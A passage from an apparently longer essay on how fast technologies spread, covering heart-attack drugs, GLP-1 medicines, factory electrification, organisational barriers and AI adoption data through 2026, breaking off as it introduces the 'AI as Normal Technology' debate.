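The same economists later studied hospitals, using the records of 2.8 million Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1986 and 2004. They looked at beta-blockers, aspirin and reperfusion (reopening the blocked artery) together. In Skinner and Staiger (2015), *Technology Diffusion and Productivity Growth in Health Care*, hospitals that sped up their adoption of these treatments had three times the survival gains of hospitals that slowed down. In an earlier draft, survival in slow hospitals was as much as ten years behind survival in fast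 ones.

Some of that difference may come from better management, since a hospital that adopts aspirin quickly probably does other things well too. Reperfusion also requires staff and equipment that a poor hospital may not be able to afford. Neither factor explains why hospitals were slow to use aspirin and beta-blockers, which required little more than a prescription.

Trials give a better idea of how many deaths the delay caused. Treating about 42 heart attack survivors with a beta-blocker for two years prevented one death. At that rate, if half of 100,000 suitable patients went without the drug, there would be about 1,200 avoidable deaths within two years.

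Doctors couldn't see this loss in their own practice. A doctor with 20 new heart attack patients a year would prevent about one death every two years by prescribing the drug, but wouldn't know which patient had been saved. In the mid-1990s, American health plans began reporting what share of their heart attack patients got beta-blockers. The share rose from about 62% in 1996 to more than 90% in 2005. Public reporting probably helped, although guidelines and hospital practice were also changing.

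By then the drug's advantage was shrinking for many patients, because hospitals had become much better at reopening arteries. In 2024, a trial of about 5,000 patients whose hearts still pumped normally found no clear benefit from beta-blockers. Hospitals that adopted the drug slowly may therefore have missed many of the years when it could do the most good.

### Why weight-loss medicines spread faster

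GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy imitate a gut hormone and reduce appetite. KFF's *1 in 8 Adults Say They Are Currently Taking a GLP-1 Drug* (2025) found that 12% of American adults were taking one for weight loss or a chronic condition in November 2025, up from 6% in a KFF poll about 18 months earlier. Use for weight loss alone rose from 3% to 11% in two years, according to a Gallup poll reported in Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Here's how many Americans say they are now taking GLP-1 drugs* (2026).

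How quickly GLP-1 drugs seem to have spread depends on the starting date. The first went on sale for diabetes in 2005, and the FDA approved one for weight loss in 2014. Unlike the 2014 drug, Wegovy spread quickly after the FDA approved it in 2021, but it was also much better. Patients inject Wegovy once a week and lost about 15% of their weight, while the 2014 drug needed daily injections and patients in its main trial lost about 8%.

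| | Tetracycline | Beta-blockers after a heart attack | GLP-1 drugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Visible effect | Within days | None | Within weeks or months |
| Marketing | Intense | Little once cheap copies were available | Intense |
| Price | Same as its rivals | Very low | High |
| Uptake | 87% of doctors in 17 months | About half of suitable patients after 13 years or so | 12% of adults, double the share 18 months earlier |

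The last row compares different things, since doctors can try a drug once without using it widely. GLP-1 drugs had also reached a smaller share of the people they could help than beta-blockers had by the mid-1990s. In the 2024 poll, only 22% of adults whose doctor had told them they were overweight or obese had ever taken one.

Price can't explain why the expensive drug spread quickly and the cheap one slowly. Wegovy's list price was about $1,350 a month at launch. Patients could see it working when they weighed themselves, and many asked their doctors for it. Its maker had a patent and large profits to protect, so it had good reason to advertise. A company selling a generic beta-blocker would have gained little by persuading doctors to prescribe more, because the doctors could choose a competitor's version. The two drugs differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered, but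 tetracycline also had a visible effect and heavy marketing.

Price slows the spread of GLP-1 drugs. About a quarter of users pay the whole cost themselves, according to Quartz's *1 in 5 U.S. adults say they've taken Ozempic or similar drugs*. Use was 22% among people aged 50 to 64 but 9% among those aged 65 and over. Medicare didn't cover the drugs for weight loss at the time, though older people may also care less about losing weight. Medicare's partial coverage, due to begin in 2026, offers a better test. If cost is the main obstacle, use should rise much faster among people just over 65 than among those just under.

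Many patients also stop taking a drug after they start. In the 2025 poll, 18% of adults had taken a GLP-1 drug at some point, so about a third of those who had tried one were no longer taking it. Some people refuse a treatment because they distrust it, as some parents did with the MMR vaccine, but others can't afford it. Four in ten American adults have skipped doses, left prescriptions unfilled or taken other steps to save money, according to KFF's *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026).

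### When caution was right

While many doctors were neglecting beta-blockers, they were quick to give heart attack survivors two other drugs, encainide and flecainide, which the FDA approved in the mid-1980s. Survivors with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, and these drugs suppress the irregular beats, so doctors prescribed them widely in the hope of preventing sudden deaths.

Then a trial compared the drugs with a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo, or about 48 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. Beta-blockers prevented about 24 deaths per 1,000 over two years, so a doctor who adopted all new heart drugs slowly might have done less harm than one who adopted them all quickly.

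Doctors can drop a drug quickly when warnings about it are prominent enough. In the summer of 1952, newspapers and the American Medical Association publicised dangerous side effects of chloramphenicol, an older rival of tetracycline. Its share of the market for similar antibiotics fell from 38% to 5% in four months, as Van den Bulte and Lilien describe. But the harm from encainide and flecainide, like that from Vioxx, was hard to notice without a trial.

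In 1987, a doctor could adopt some new heart drugs and wait on others, depending on the evidence. Large trials had already found fewer deaths among heart attack patients who took beta-blockers. For encainide and flecainide, doctors knew only that the drugs made heartbeats more regular.

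## Why organisations are slow to change

A hospital could start using beta-blockers as soon as its doctors prescribed them. Many other technologies bring benefits only after an organisation has changed how it works, and buying the technology is a small part of that change. The economic historian Paul David (1990) made electric motors in factories the standard example.

### Electric motors in factories

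In the early 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines in most American factories. It turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts ran from the shafts down to the machines (Devine, 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

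Factories began using electric motors around 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. One motor in a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. The mill could now use power from a dam upriver, but the factory floor had not changed.

In the 1890s, some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving was less than 1% of total costs.

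The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, known as unit drive. Owners could then remove the shafts and place machines in the order of the work, so materials travelled less far. Cranes could move freely overhead, workers had better light and cleaner air, and a broken motor stopped only one machine. In 1901, an engineering professor summarised reports from manufacturers, who had often gained 20 to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers. People who liked the new system probably wrote most of those reports, so the typical gain may have been smaller. But even a 5% gain in output would have been worth several times the fuel saving.

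The spread of electric motors and the rise in productivity happened at different times. This table uses Devine's figures for American manufacturing:

| Year | Electric share of the power capacity that drove machinery | Growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | Under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | 53% | 12% |
| 1929 | 78% | 72% |

Electric motors provided more than half of factory power in 1919, after a decade of unusually slow productivity growth. A motor that turned an old shaft counted as electric power, so the share is a poor measure of how many factories had reorganised. Nobody collected figures on unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, but Devine infers from engineers' debates, textbooks and the design of machine tools that unit drive became the main system only after the First World War.

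David explains the delay mainly by the fact that replacing a factory that still worked was unprofitable, so waiting was sensible rather than a sign of friction. Cheap electricity also came late, as the price of power from electric utilities fell substantially only after about 1914 (David and Wright, 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*).

Price explains other parts of the delay less well. Toolmakers had to redesign their machines to take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30% of their models. An owner who wanted unit drive that year and could afford it would still have struggled to buy everything he needed. Some owners never converted. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its old shafts with electric motors in 1962.

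Electric motors don't explain all of the productivity growth of the 1920s. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade before. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers changed jobs less often. Motors probably mattered a lot, because productivity grew faster in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, and output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest. But higher wages and better hiring also affected most industries, and it is hard to say how much each contributed.

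### The productivity J-curve

Before a technology pays off, firms need to invest in redesign, training, software and new procedures. Economists call this complementary investment, and firms often spend more on it than on the technology itself. This spending also distorts productivity figures, because statisticians count the goods a firm sells but mostly miss the value of its new procedures and skills.

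Suppose a firm has 100 employees, who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. It buys an AI system and takes ten people off production for two years to redesign procedures and train their colleagues. In the third year the ten go back to production, and all 100 employees produce 5% more than before.

| Year | People making goods | Goods produced | Measured output per employee | Output including the value of the new procedures |
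| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 100 | $10 million | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| 2 | 90 | $9 million | $90,000 | $10 million |
| 3 onwards | 100 | $10.5 million | $105,000 | $10.5 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, then rises by almost 17% in the third year. The firm gives up $2 million of goods and then gains $500,000 a year, so it breaks even only at the end of the sixth year, not counting interest or the cost of the AI system. The last column assumes that the new procedures are worth what they cost.

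Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show that the same thing can happen to a whole economy, and named the pattern after the shape of the graph. In their model, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly:

true growth − measured growth = h × s × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

Here h is the hidden investment that goes with each dollar of visible investment, and s is visible investment as a share of output. Suppose companies spend 0.5% of output on AI equipment and software, and each dollar needs $3 of hidden investment. If AI investment grows by 40% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured productivity growth is too low by 3 × 0.5% × 30%, or 0.45 percentage points a year. If investment later levels off while the stock still grows by 10%, measured growth is too high by 0.15 percentage points a year.

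Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimate h from how much more investors will pay for a company than its visible assets cost. In the published version (2021), they conclude that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level once hidden investment connected with computers and software is counted. In an earlier abstract, they described the effects of AI as still small but growing.

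The estimate depends heavily on share prices. Investors may also pay more for a technology company because it has little competition or because they are too optimistic about it, and the method would count some of that extra as hidden investment. The J-curve is hard to test early on. If a firm spends two years reorganising around a useless product, its measured productivity falls just as it does for the firm in the example, so a dip alone doesn't show that a rise will follow.

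### Staff who lose from the change

Even a small change can fail if the people who have to make it would lose money. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2014), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, tested this in Sialkot, Pakistan, which makes about 40% of the world's soccer balls. Workers cut the balls' panels from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. The economists designed a new die that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It reduces total costs by about 1%, which is worth having in an industry with profit margins of 8%.

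In May 2012, the researchers gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms. They expected it to catch on quickly and planned to study how it spread to other firms. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 had used it to make more than 1,000 balls. One firm that hadn't received a free die had bought 32 dies, so the die clearly worked.

When the economists asked the other firms why they weren't using the new die, the most common answer was that the cutters were unwilling. More than 90% of firms paid cutters for each piece, with no reward for saving material. The die slowed cutters down while they learned to use it, so they would lose pay while the owner got the savings. Some cutters told their employers that the die didn't work well. The firm that bought 32 dies paid its workers a monthly salary plus a bonus.

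In September 2013, the economists randomly split the firms that had received the die and were still in business into two groups. They reminded one group of the benefits and offered another demonstration. In the other group, they also explained the pay problem to the owner and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's wages, if they showed the owner within a month that they could use the die. Of the 13 firms in each group that hadn't already adopted the die, five adopted it in the group with bonuses and none in the other.

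The sample is small, but if the bonuses had made no difference, all five adopters would have ended up in that group only about 2% of the time. The ability of workers and managers, the size of the firm and the quality of its products did not explain who adopted, according to J-PAL's *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in such trials. It is less clear why the bonuses worked. They paid the workers, but they also led an employee to show the owner that the die was useful, and the owners had just heard an explanation of the problem.

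The bonuses cost $270 per firm. The die could save the median firm about $490 a month, so an owner who had paid the bonuses himself would have recovered the money in under three weeks. Atkin and colleagues suggest that owners either didn't think of changing how they paid people or expected it to cause too much trouble, but it isn't possible to tell which from the experiment. Eight of the 13 firms in the bonus group still didn't adopt the die, so pay can't have been the only obstacle.

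The same conflict could arise with AI. An employee who finds that a chatbot can do half her work has little reason to tell her manager if she expects to be given more work or made redundant. If a law firm charges by the hour, the whole firm has this problem, because faster work reduces what it can bill.

### Tasks that depend on one another

AT&T ran most of America's telephone system and built its own equipment. It had far more money and expertise than a soccer-ball maker in Sialkot, yet it took nearly 90 years to replace the operators who connected calls by hand. An inventor devised an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Its last manual exchange, on a Californian island, closed in 1978.

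*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes AT&T's early delay in replacing telephone operators mainly to the effect that connecting calls had on almost everything else the company did. AT&T had built its equipment, prices, accounting, billing and customer service around operators. To replace them with machines, it had to change all of these and teach its customers to dial.

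AT&T had a strong reason to make the effort. The number of possible connections between n telephones is n(n − 1)/2, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 telephones and 5 billion for 100,000. Operators in large cities couldn't keep up, and by the 1920s operators made up over half of the company's workforce.

In a small town, by contrast, a few operators could handle the calls, and an automatic exchange wasn't worth its cost until the equipment improved or the town grew. Most of the delay after 1919 was therefore probably sensible. AT&T automated more than half of the American network between 1920 and 1940, according to Feigenbaum and Gross in *Answering the Call of Automation*. It spent the next four decades, interrupted at first by the war, on the exchanges where automation offered less benefit. The 30 years before 1919 are therefore better evidence of friction than the full 90, though the switch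 was still improving during those years.

AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so no competitor could take its customers by automating faster. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that this explains the delay, because the rules let AT&T raise its prices to cover investments such as automatic switches. But a company with serious rivals might still have automated sooner, and the history of one company can't show how much sooner.

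Some technologies avoid the problem because they replace one task and leave the others unchanged. Farmers could plant hybrid corn with the equipment they already had. A bank can replace one program for detecting fraud with a better one, with little change to the rest of the bank. But to get the full benefit of barcode scanners in the 1970s, supermarkets needed new inventory software, retrained staff and suppliers who printed barcodes on their packaging. AI has uses of both kinds, so a single adoption rate for AI combines changes that take a week with others that take years.

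### Managers who don't know what they are missing

Managers can also be slow to adopt a better method because they don't know it exists or don't believe it would help them. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) found that few of the large textile firms it studied near Mumbai used routine practices such as recording defects, servicing machines on a schedule and tracking stock, which factories elsewhere had used for decades.

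The economists paid a consulting firm to spend a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. At 14 of these, chosen at random, the consultants then spent four months helping managers fix the problems. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year compared with the other six. The economists estimated that the consulting raised annual profit by roughly $300,000 per plant. At market rates it would have cost about $250,000 per plant, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

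The firms had passed up this profit mainly because their owners lacked information. Some had never heard of the practices. Others had, but assumed that their own quality was good enough because it was no worse than their neighbours'. Badly managed firms survived competition because well-managed ones grew slowly. Owners trusted only relatives to run a plant, so they could expand only when a son or brother was available to manage a new one.

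The sample was small, and the firms that agreed to take part may have been unusually open to advice. But when Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) returned in 2017 for *Do Management Interventions Last?*, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors were too busy. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms.

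Owners in Sialkot lacked accurate information because their workers had a reason to withhold it, whereas in Mumbai often nobody in the firm had it. Bonuses for workers wouldn't have helped the Mumbai textile firms much, and consultants in Sialkot would have met the same resistance from the cutters unless the cutters' pay also changed.

### AI inside firms in 2026

Software developers are a good group for studying organisational delays because they adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A study of 802 developers (He et al., 2026) found that their output of code changes doubled, so they were clearly using the technology. However, the number of changes is only a rough measure of useful work, since a developer can split one large change into several small ones.

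Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

A bottleneck is enough to explain the gap between coding and releases. Someone also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. If coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release and AI makes it k times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then:

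releases with AI / releases without AI = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

An increase of 180% means that k is 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the formula gives 1.30, which matches the 30% increase. Even if coding took no time, releases would rise by only 56%. The 180% is the top of a range, so the true share could be different, but the example shows that the results can occur without anyone being lazy or stubborn.

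Downloads are harder to explain this way. People have limited time for new software, so more releases may just compete for the same users. The extra releases may also be less useful than the earlier ones, because AI makes it worthwhile to write programs that nobody would have bothered with before. In that case, faster reviews and tests would produce more software but not much more value.

In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey covering many kinds of work, the consulting firm McKinsey reported that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. That was up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%.

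We would expect this from the J-curve, since companies that began scaling up agents within the past year would still be paying for the reorganisation. We would also expect it if agents don't yet work well enough to be worth their cost. Competition could also explain it, because if every company in an industry cuts its costs, customers may get the savings as lower prices, leaving profits unchanged. The survey also relies on managers' reports about their own companies, and managers may find it hard to separate AI's effect on profit from everything else that happened that year.

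So the evidence for a new bottleneck is fairly good in software, where coding sped up and later steps didn't keep pace. For large companies in general, the survey doesn't show whether the problem is slow reorganisation or weak products. A better test would follow the companies that were scaling up agents in 2025. If slow reorganisation explains their missing profits, the profits should start to appear within a few years, and companies that redesigned their work should do better than those that only bought the software. If the products are weak, redesigning the work won't help much.

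### How new firms replace slow ones

An industry can change even if none of its existing firms do. A new firm has no old factory to write off, no pay scheme that penalises the new method and no billing system built around operators. Devine notes that electric utilities found it easier to sell power to manufacturers building new plants than to those already generating their own, because a new plant could be designed around unit drive from the start.

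This kind of replacement can account for most of an industry's progress. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2006) found that almost all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones. Many of the new shops belonged to large national chains, though, so an established company can also change by opening new sites instead of converting old ones.

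How long replacement takes depends on how much faster the new firms grow. If their sales grow by a fraction g each year relative to those of the old firms, the time they need to go from 1% of the market to half of it is:

years = ln(99) / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth of new firms relative to old ones | Years from 1% of the market to half |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 48 |
| 25% | 21 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 7 |

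Walmart opened its first shop in 1962 and grew very fast, but it didn't become America's largest retailer until about 1990. It had to build shops and warehouses and hire hundreds of thousands of people. A company that sells software over the internet can grow much faster, and AI may let new firms in other industries grow with fewer employees.

New firms can replace slow ones only where customers are free to switch and newcomers are free to enter. Competitors couldn't take AT&T's customers for most of the twentieth century, and the better textile firms near Mumbai couldn't expand because they lacked managers they trusted. A start-up with a better way to run a hospital needs a building, licences, doctors and contracts with insurers before it can treat its first patient.

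## How fast technologies have spread, from electricity to AI

If technologies now spread much faster than electric motors and dial telephones did, those cases are a poor guide to AI. Economists mostly compare technologies as different as the steamship and the internet by intensity of use and by adoption lag, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country.

### How long technologies take to arrive

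*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and adopted newer technologies faster.

Few countries recorded when a technology first arrived, so the economists infer the date from how its use grew later. A simplified version of their equation is:

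ln(use) = a + g × t + b × ln(t − τ − D)

Here t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The constant a sets the level of use, and g is the long-run growth rate of use. The last term raises the growth rate by b divided by the number of years since the technology arrived, so use grows fastest just after arrival.

Suppose b is 1 and someone invented the technology in 1880. If its use in 1950 is growing 5 percentage points a year faster than in the long run, it must have arrived 20 years earlier, in 1930, so the adoption lag is 50 years. Adopting later shifts a country's curve to the right, and using the technology less shifts it down.

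The method assumes that the curve bends in the same way everywhere. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, tested this with 25 technologies in 139 countries and found no significant difference in 94% of cases. They could estimate a plausible and precise lag for only 65% of technology-country pairs. For the rest, the data usually started too late to show the bend. Many of these missing pairs may be cases of early adoption, so the average lag of 42 years could be too long.

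| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 years |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 years |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 47 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |

The lags for recent technologies are short partly because slow countries are missing from the data. A study published 34 years after the internet was invented couldn't include a country that took 40 years to get it. But lags had already fallen a lot by the time of the car, and the records for cars are long enough to show a lag of more than a century. Much of the acceleration is therefore real, and it began long before computers.

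The lag also depends on what counts as the invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the data and found average lags of 2 years for 4G mobile networks, 37 for electric cars and 56 for solar power. They measure the 4G lag from its commercial launch in 2009, but the solar lag from the first silicon cell in 1954. Solar power was too expensive for most uses for decades after that, so most of the 56 years weren't a delay in adopting a better product.

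### Earlier arrival, lower use

While technologies have been reaching poorer countries sooner, the gap in how much those countries use them has widened. These figures come from Comin and Mestieri's fitted trends:

| Year of invention | Lag in Western countries | Lag elsewhere | Intensity of use elsewhere, compared with the West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1820 | 37 years | 79 years | 55% |
| 1900 | 20 years | 34 years | 37% |
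| 1980 | 11 years | 14 years | 25% |

In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how long countries took to adopt technologies and how intensively they used them together explain about three quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000. Adoption lags mattered most in the nineteenth century and intensity of use in the twentieth, so the date when a technology arrives has become a worse guide to its economic effects.

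The evidence is weak for the "dramatic reversal" that WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) describes, in which poorer countries are catching up in their use of digital technologies. Fink and his coauthors find that the gap closes for 2G, 3G and 4G, but they count everyone within reach of a network, including people who have no phone. They estimate that internet use in developing countries is only about 44% of the level in advanced ones.

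### How new technologies spread across America

Even within one rich country, the jobs that a technology creates can stay geographically concentrated for decades. Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *The Diffusion of New Technologies*, followed 1,286 technologies across the United States. They searched patents for phrases that didn't exist before 1970, and used Wikipedia to check that each phrase named a technology rather than, say, a management term. They found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned these technologies.

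Researchers estimate that a new technology's jobs take over 50 years to spread evenly across 917 urban areas. This is a rough extrapolation from the first decade, when the unevenness falls by 18.5%. If it kept falling by the same amount each decade, the jobs would be spread evenly after about 54 years. But if each decade removed 18.5% of the remaining unevenness, more than a third of it would still be there after 50 years.

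Jobs using a new technology spread faster than jobs developing it, which tend to stay near where the technology began. The jobs also open up slowly to people without a college degree. The share requiring one falls from 57% at first to about 50% after 30 years. In 2015, only 30% of Americans had a college degree.

Customers can adopt a technology in much less than the 50 years found in these results. Most Americans had a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone, wherever the engineers lived. Employers also stop mentioning a technology once everyone uses it, so job advertisements may miss the last stage of its spread.

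### Technologies that leave no curve

All these averages come from technologies that succeeded. Comin and Mestieri chose their 25 technologies from a database of 104 because they needed data from many countries and from the early years. Kalyani and colleagues looked for technologies in influential patents. A product that almost nobody adopted would probably not appear in either study.

Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew more than twice as fast as its rivals and carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only 14 of the planes entered service. Anyone who had forecast the spread of supersonic travel from the average lag of past successes would have been badly wrong, because that average doesn't measure how likely a new technology is to succeed.

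Comparing AI with electricity or the internet therefore assumes that AI will succeed too. That assumption is reasonable for chatbots, because so many people already use them, but less so for any particular product a company builds on the same models.

### AI by users, firms, hours and revenue

By number of users, AI has spread very quickly. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week, up from 100 million in November 2023. But the figure is OpenAI's own count, and it doesn't show how much people use ChatGPT.

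In the United States, 54.6% of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in 2025, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* breaks down the figures from their survey:

| Share of adults using generative AI | August 2024 | August 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For any purpose | 44.6% | 54.6% |
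| Outside work | 36.0% | 48.7% |
| At work | 33.3% | 37.4% |

AI use outside work grew about three times as much as use at work. One likely reason is that people at home don't need an employer's approval or have to fit AI into anyone else's work.

Firms are further behind. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, about 18% of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. If adoption followed a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, κ would be about 0.38. Adoption would take roughly 12 years to rise from 10% to 90% of firms, and half of firms would use AI by the end of 2029. This projection is very rough. Because of rounding in the two survey figures alone, the 12 years could be anywhere from 9 to 16, and nobody knows the ceiling.

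Other surveys give much higher numbers. According to a Federal Reserve note described by TechInformed, about 41% of workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, and 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Large firms can explain much of the difference. If 18% of firms employ 78% of workers, the average adopter has about 16 times as many workers as the average non-adopter. The surveys also differ in their questions and respondents, so we can't combine their results exactly.

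Hours saved are a better measure of how intensively people use AI at work. Bick and his colleagues ask people who used AI for their job in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it. Vistage reports that the time saved in early 2025 came to 1.6% of all American working hours. In a 40-hour week, that is an average of 38 minutes across all workers, or roughly an hour and three quarters for each person who uses AI at work. People may misjudge how much time they save, and they may not use that time to produce more.

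The share of hours saved has risen steadily since, according to The FRED Blog. But it was still small by the second quarter of 2026, as Poleg notes, although nearly four in ten workers had used AI for their job in the previous week. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) likewise describes adoption as widespread but shallow. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but at least half use it in only 40% of occupations.

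Revenue measures what customers pay, so people who only try a free chatbot don't inflate it. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In September 2026 it was nearing $70 billion, according to unnamed sources (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Anthropic's was above $65 billion at the end of July 2026, according to one source (Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026).

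The two 2026 figures are uncertain. Reports in August had put OpenAI's annualised revenue at just over $40 billion, so either sales jumped within weeks or the reports used different definitions. Annualised figures also project a short period's revenue over a whole year, and neither company has yet earned that much in a year. If both figures are right, the companies' combined annualised revenue equals about 0.1% of world output, which is a lot for such young products but a small part of the economy.

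AI use also varies widely between countries. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divided each country's share of the use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude by its share of the world's working-age population. A country scores 1 if the two shares are equal. Israel scored 7 and Singapore 4.6, while India scored 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. Per person of working age, Israel therefore used Claude about 26 times as much as India.

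The index covers only one company's chatbot, and people in some countries may prefer a competitor's. But use rises strongly with income, as it did for older technologies. WIPO reports that ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its launch. AI's adoption lag is therefore close to zero, but how much people use it still varies widely between countries.

### Whether AI has spread faster than the personal computer

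Appel and colleagues call the speed of AI adoption unprecedented. They note that personal computers took about 20 years after 1981 to reach most American homes. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a more direct comparison, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while only 20% used personal computers within three years. But they doubt that AI has really spread faster.

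One reason is cost. IBM's first personal computer cost at least $1,565 in 1981, or more than $5,000 in today's money. ChatGPT was free to try on a computer or phone that people already had. In a threshold model, a person would try ChatGPT even if they expected it to be worth only a few minutes of their time, but would buy a computer only if they expected a much larger benefit. Comparing how many people have tried each product therefore exaggerates how much they value AI relative to the computer.

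Measuring adoption by hours of use could even reverse the result. Suppose 20% of adults used a computer for ten hours a week, and 40% used AI for two. The average across all adults would be two hours a week for computers and 0.8 for AI. These numbers are invented, and the essay gives no hours for early computers, so the example shows only that AI may have spread more slowly by this measure.

The choice of starting date matters less. Counting from the Apple II in 1977 instead of the IBM PC in 1981 would make the personal computer's spread look even slower.

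AI has clearly gained users faster than earlier technologies did, but whether it has also spread faster by hours of use is unsettled. The lead in users is real, though AI's low cost explains much of it. AI users also didn't have to wait for equipment, because computers, phones and the internet had already spread over the preceding decades.

### What fast adoption has in common

The type of technology seems to affect the lag more than the country does. In an earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008) found that differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries 18%. In the cases so far, fast adoption is associated with four features: people can use their existing equipment, they don't need permission, they can easily stop, and the person who decides whether to adopt the technology benefits from it.

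| Technology | Needs new equipment | Needs permission | Easy to stop | Benefits the person who decides | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa | No | No | Yes | Yes | 10% to 90% in about four years |
| Chatbots outside work | No | No | Yes | Yes | 49% of working-age Americans in under three years |
| Beta-blockers after a heart attack | No | Yes, before sale | Yes | Hardly, since the patient benefits and the doctor can't see it | About half of suitable patients after more than a decade |
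| A motor for each factory machine | Yes | No | No | Yes | Decades |

The same AI model can have all four features in one job and few of them in another. An employee can ask a chatbot to improve an email and ignore the answer, but a company that wants AI to run its accounts has to reorganise first. Appel and colleagues suggest reorganising can include costly work on the company's data, because the model can't do complex tasks without the right information.

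The list comes from these cases, so it should be tested on different ones. Genetically modified cotton has every feature on the list except that it needs regulatory approval. Farmers can plant it with their usual machines, try it on one field and keep the extra profit, so we would expect a long wait for approval and then fast adoption. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to approval. Modified cotton reached 80% of cotton cropland in about ten years in the United States and five in South Africa, where it spread faster partly because the country had streamlined its approvals. This fits the list, although breeders spend part of the 16.5 years adapting the plants to local conditions, so the wait is not all due to regulation.

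Electric cars are a harder test of the list, which predicts that they will spread slowly. They need chargers, cost a lot and are expensive to give up, and some of the benefit goes to other people as cleaner air. Yet in Norway their share of new car sales rose from about 3% in 2012 to 89% in 2024. The government had exempted them from heavy purchase taxes, which made up for several of the features they lacked. Even so, only about 27% of the cars on Norway's roads were electric in September 2024, because most owners still had a working petrol or diesel car.

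## The argument that slow adoption will keep AI's effects gradual

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy about as slowly as electric motors did. They set out their argument in April 2025 in "AI as Normal Technology", their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. It runs roughly as follows:

1. AI affects the world when people use it, so a better model changes little until someone builds a product on it and others adopt it.
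2. Where mistakes are costly, safety concerns and regulation slow adoption.
3. Elsewhere, people and organisations still have to change how they work, which takes years.
4. Developers of many products need experience from real use, and they can't collect it quickly without putting people at risk.
5. The large economic effects will therefore take decades, even if AI methods improve at any speed.

Two weeks earlier, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far exceeds human ability. The two teams have debated each other since.

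### Effects come from use

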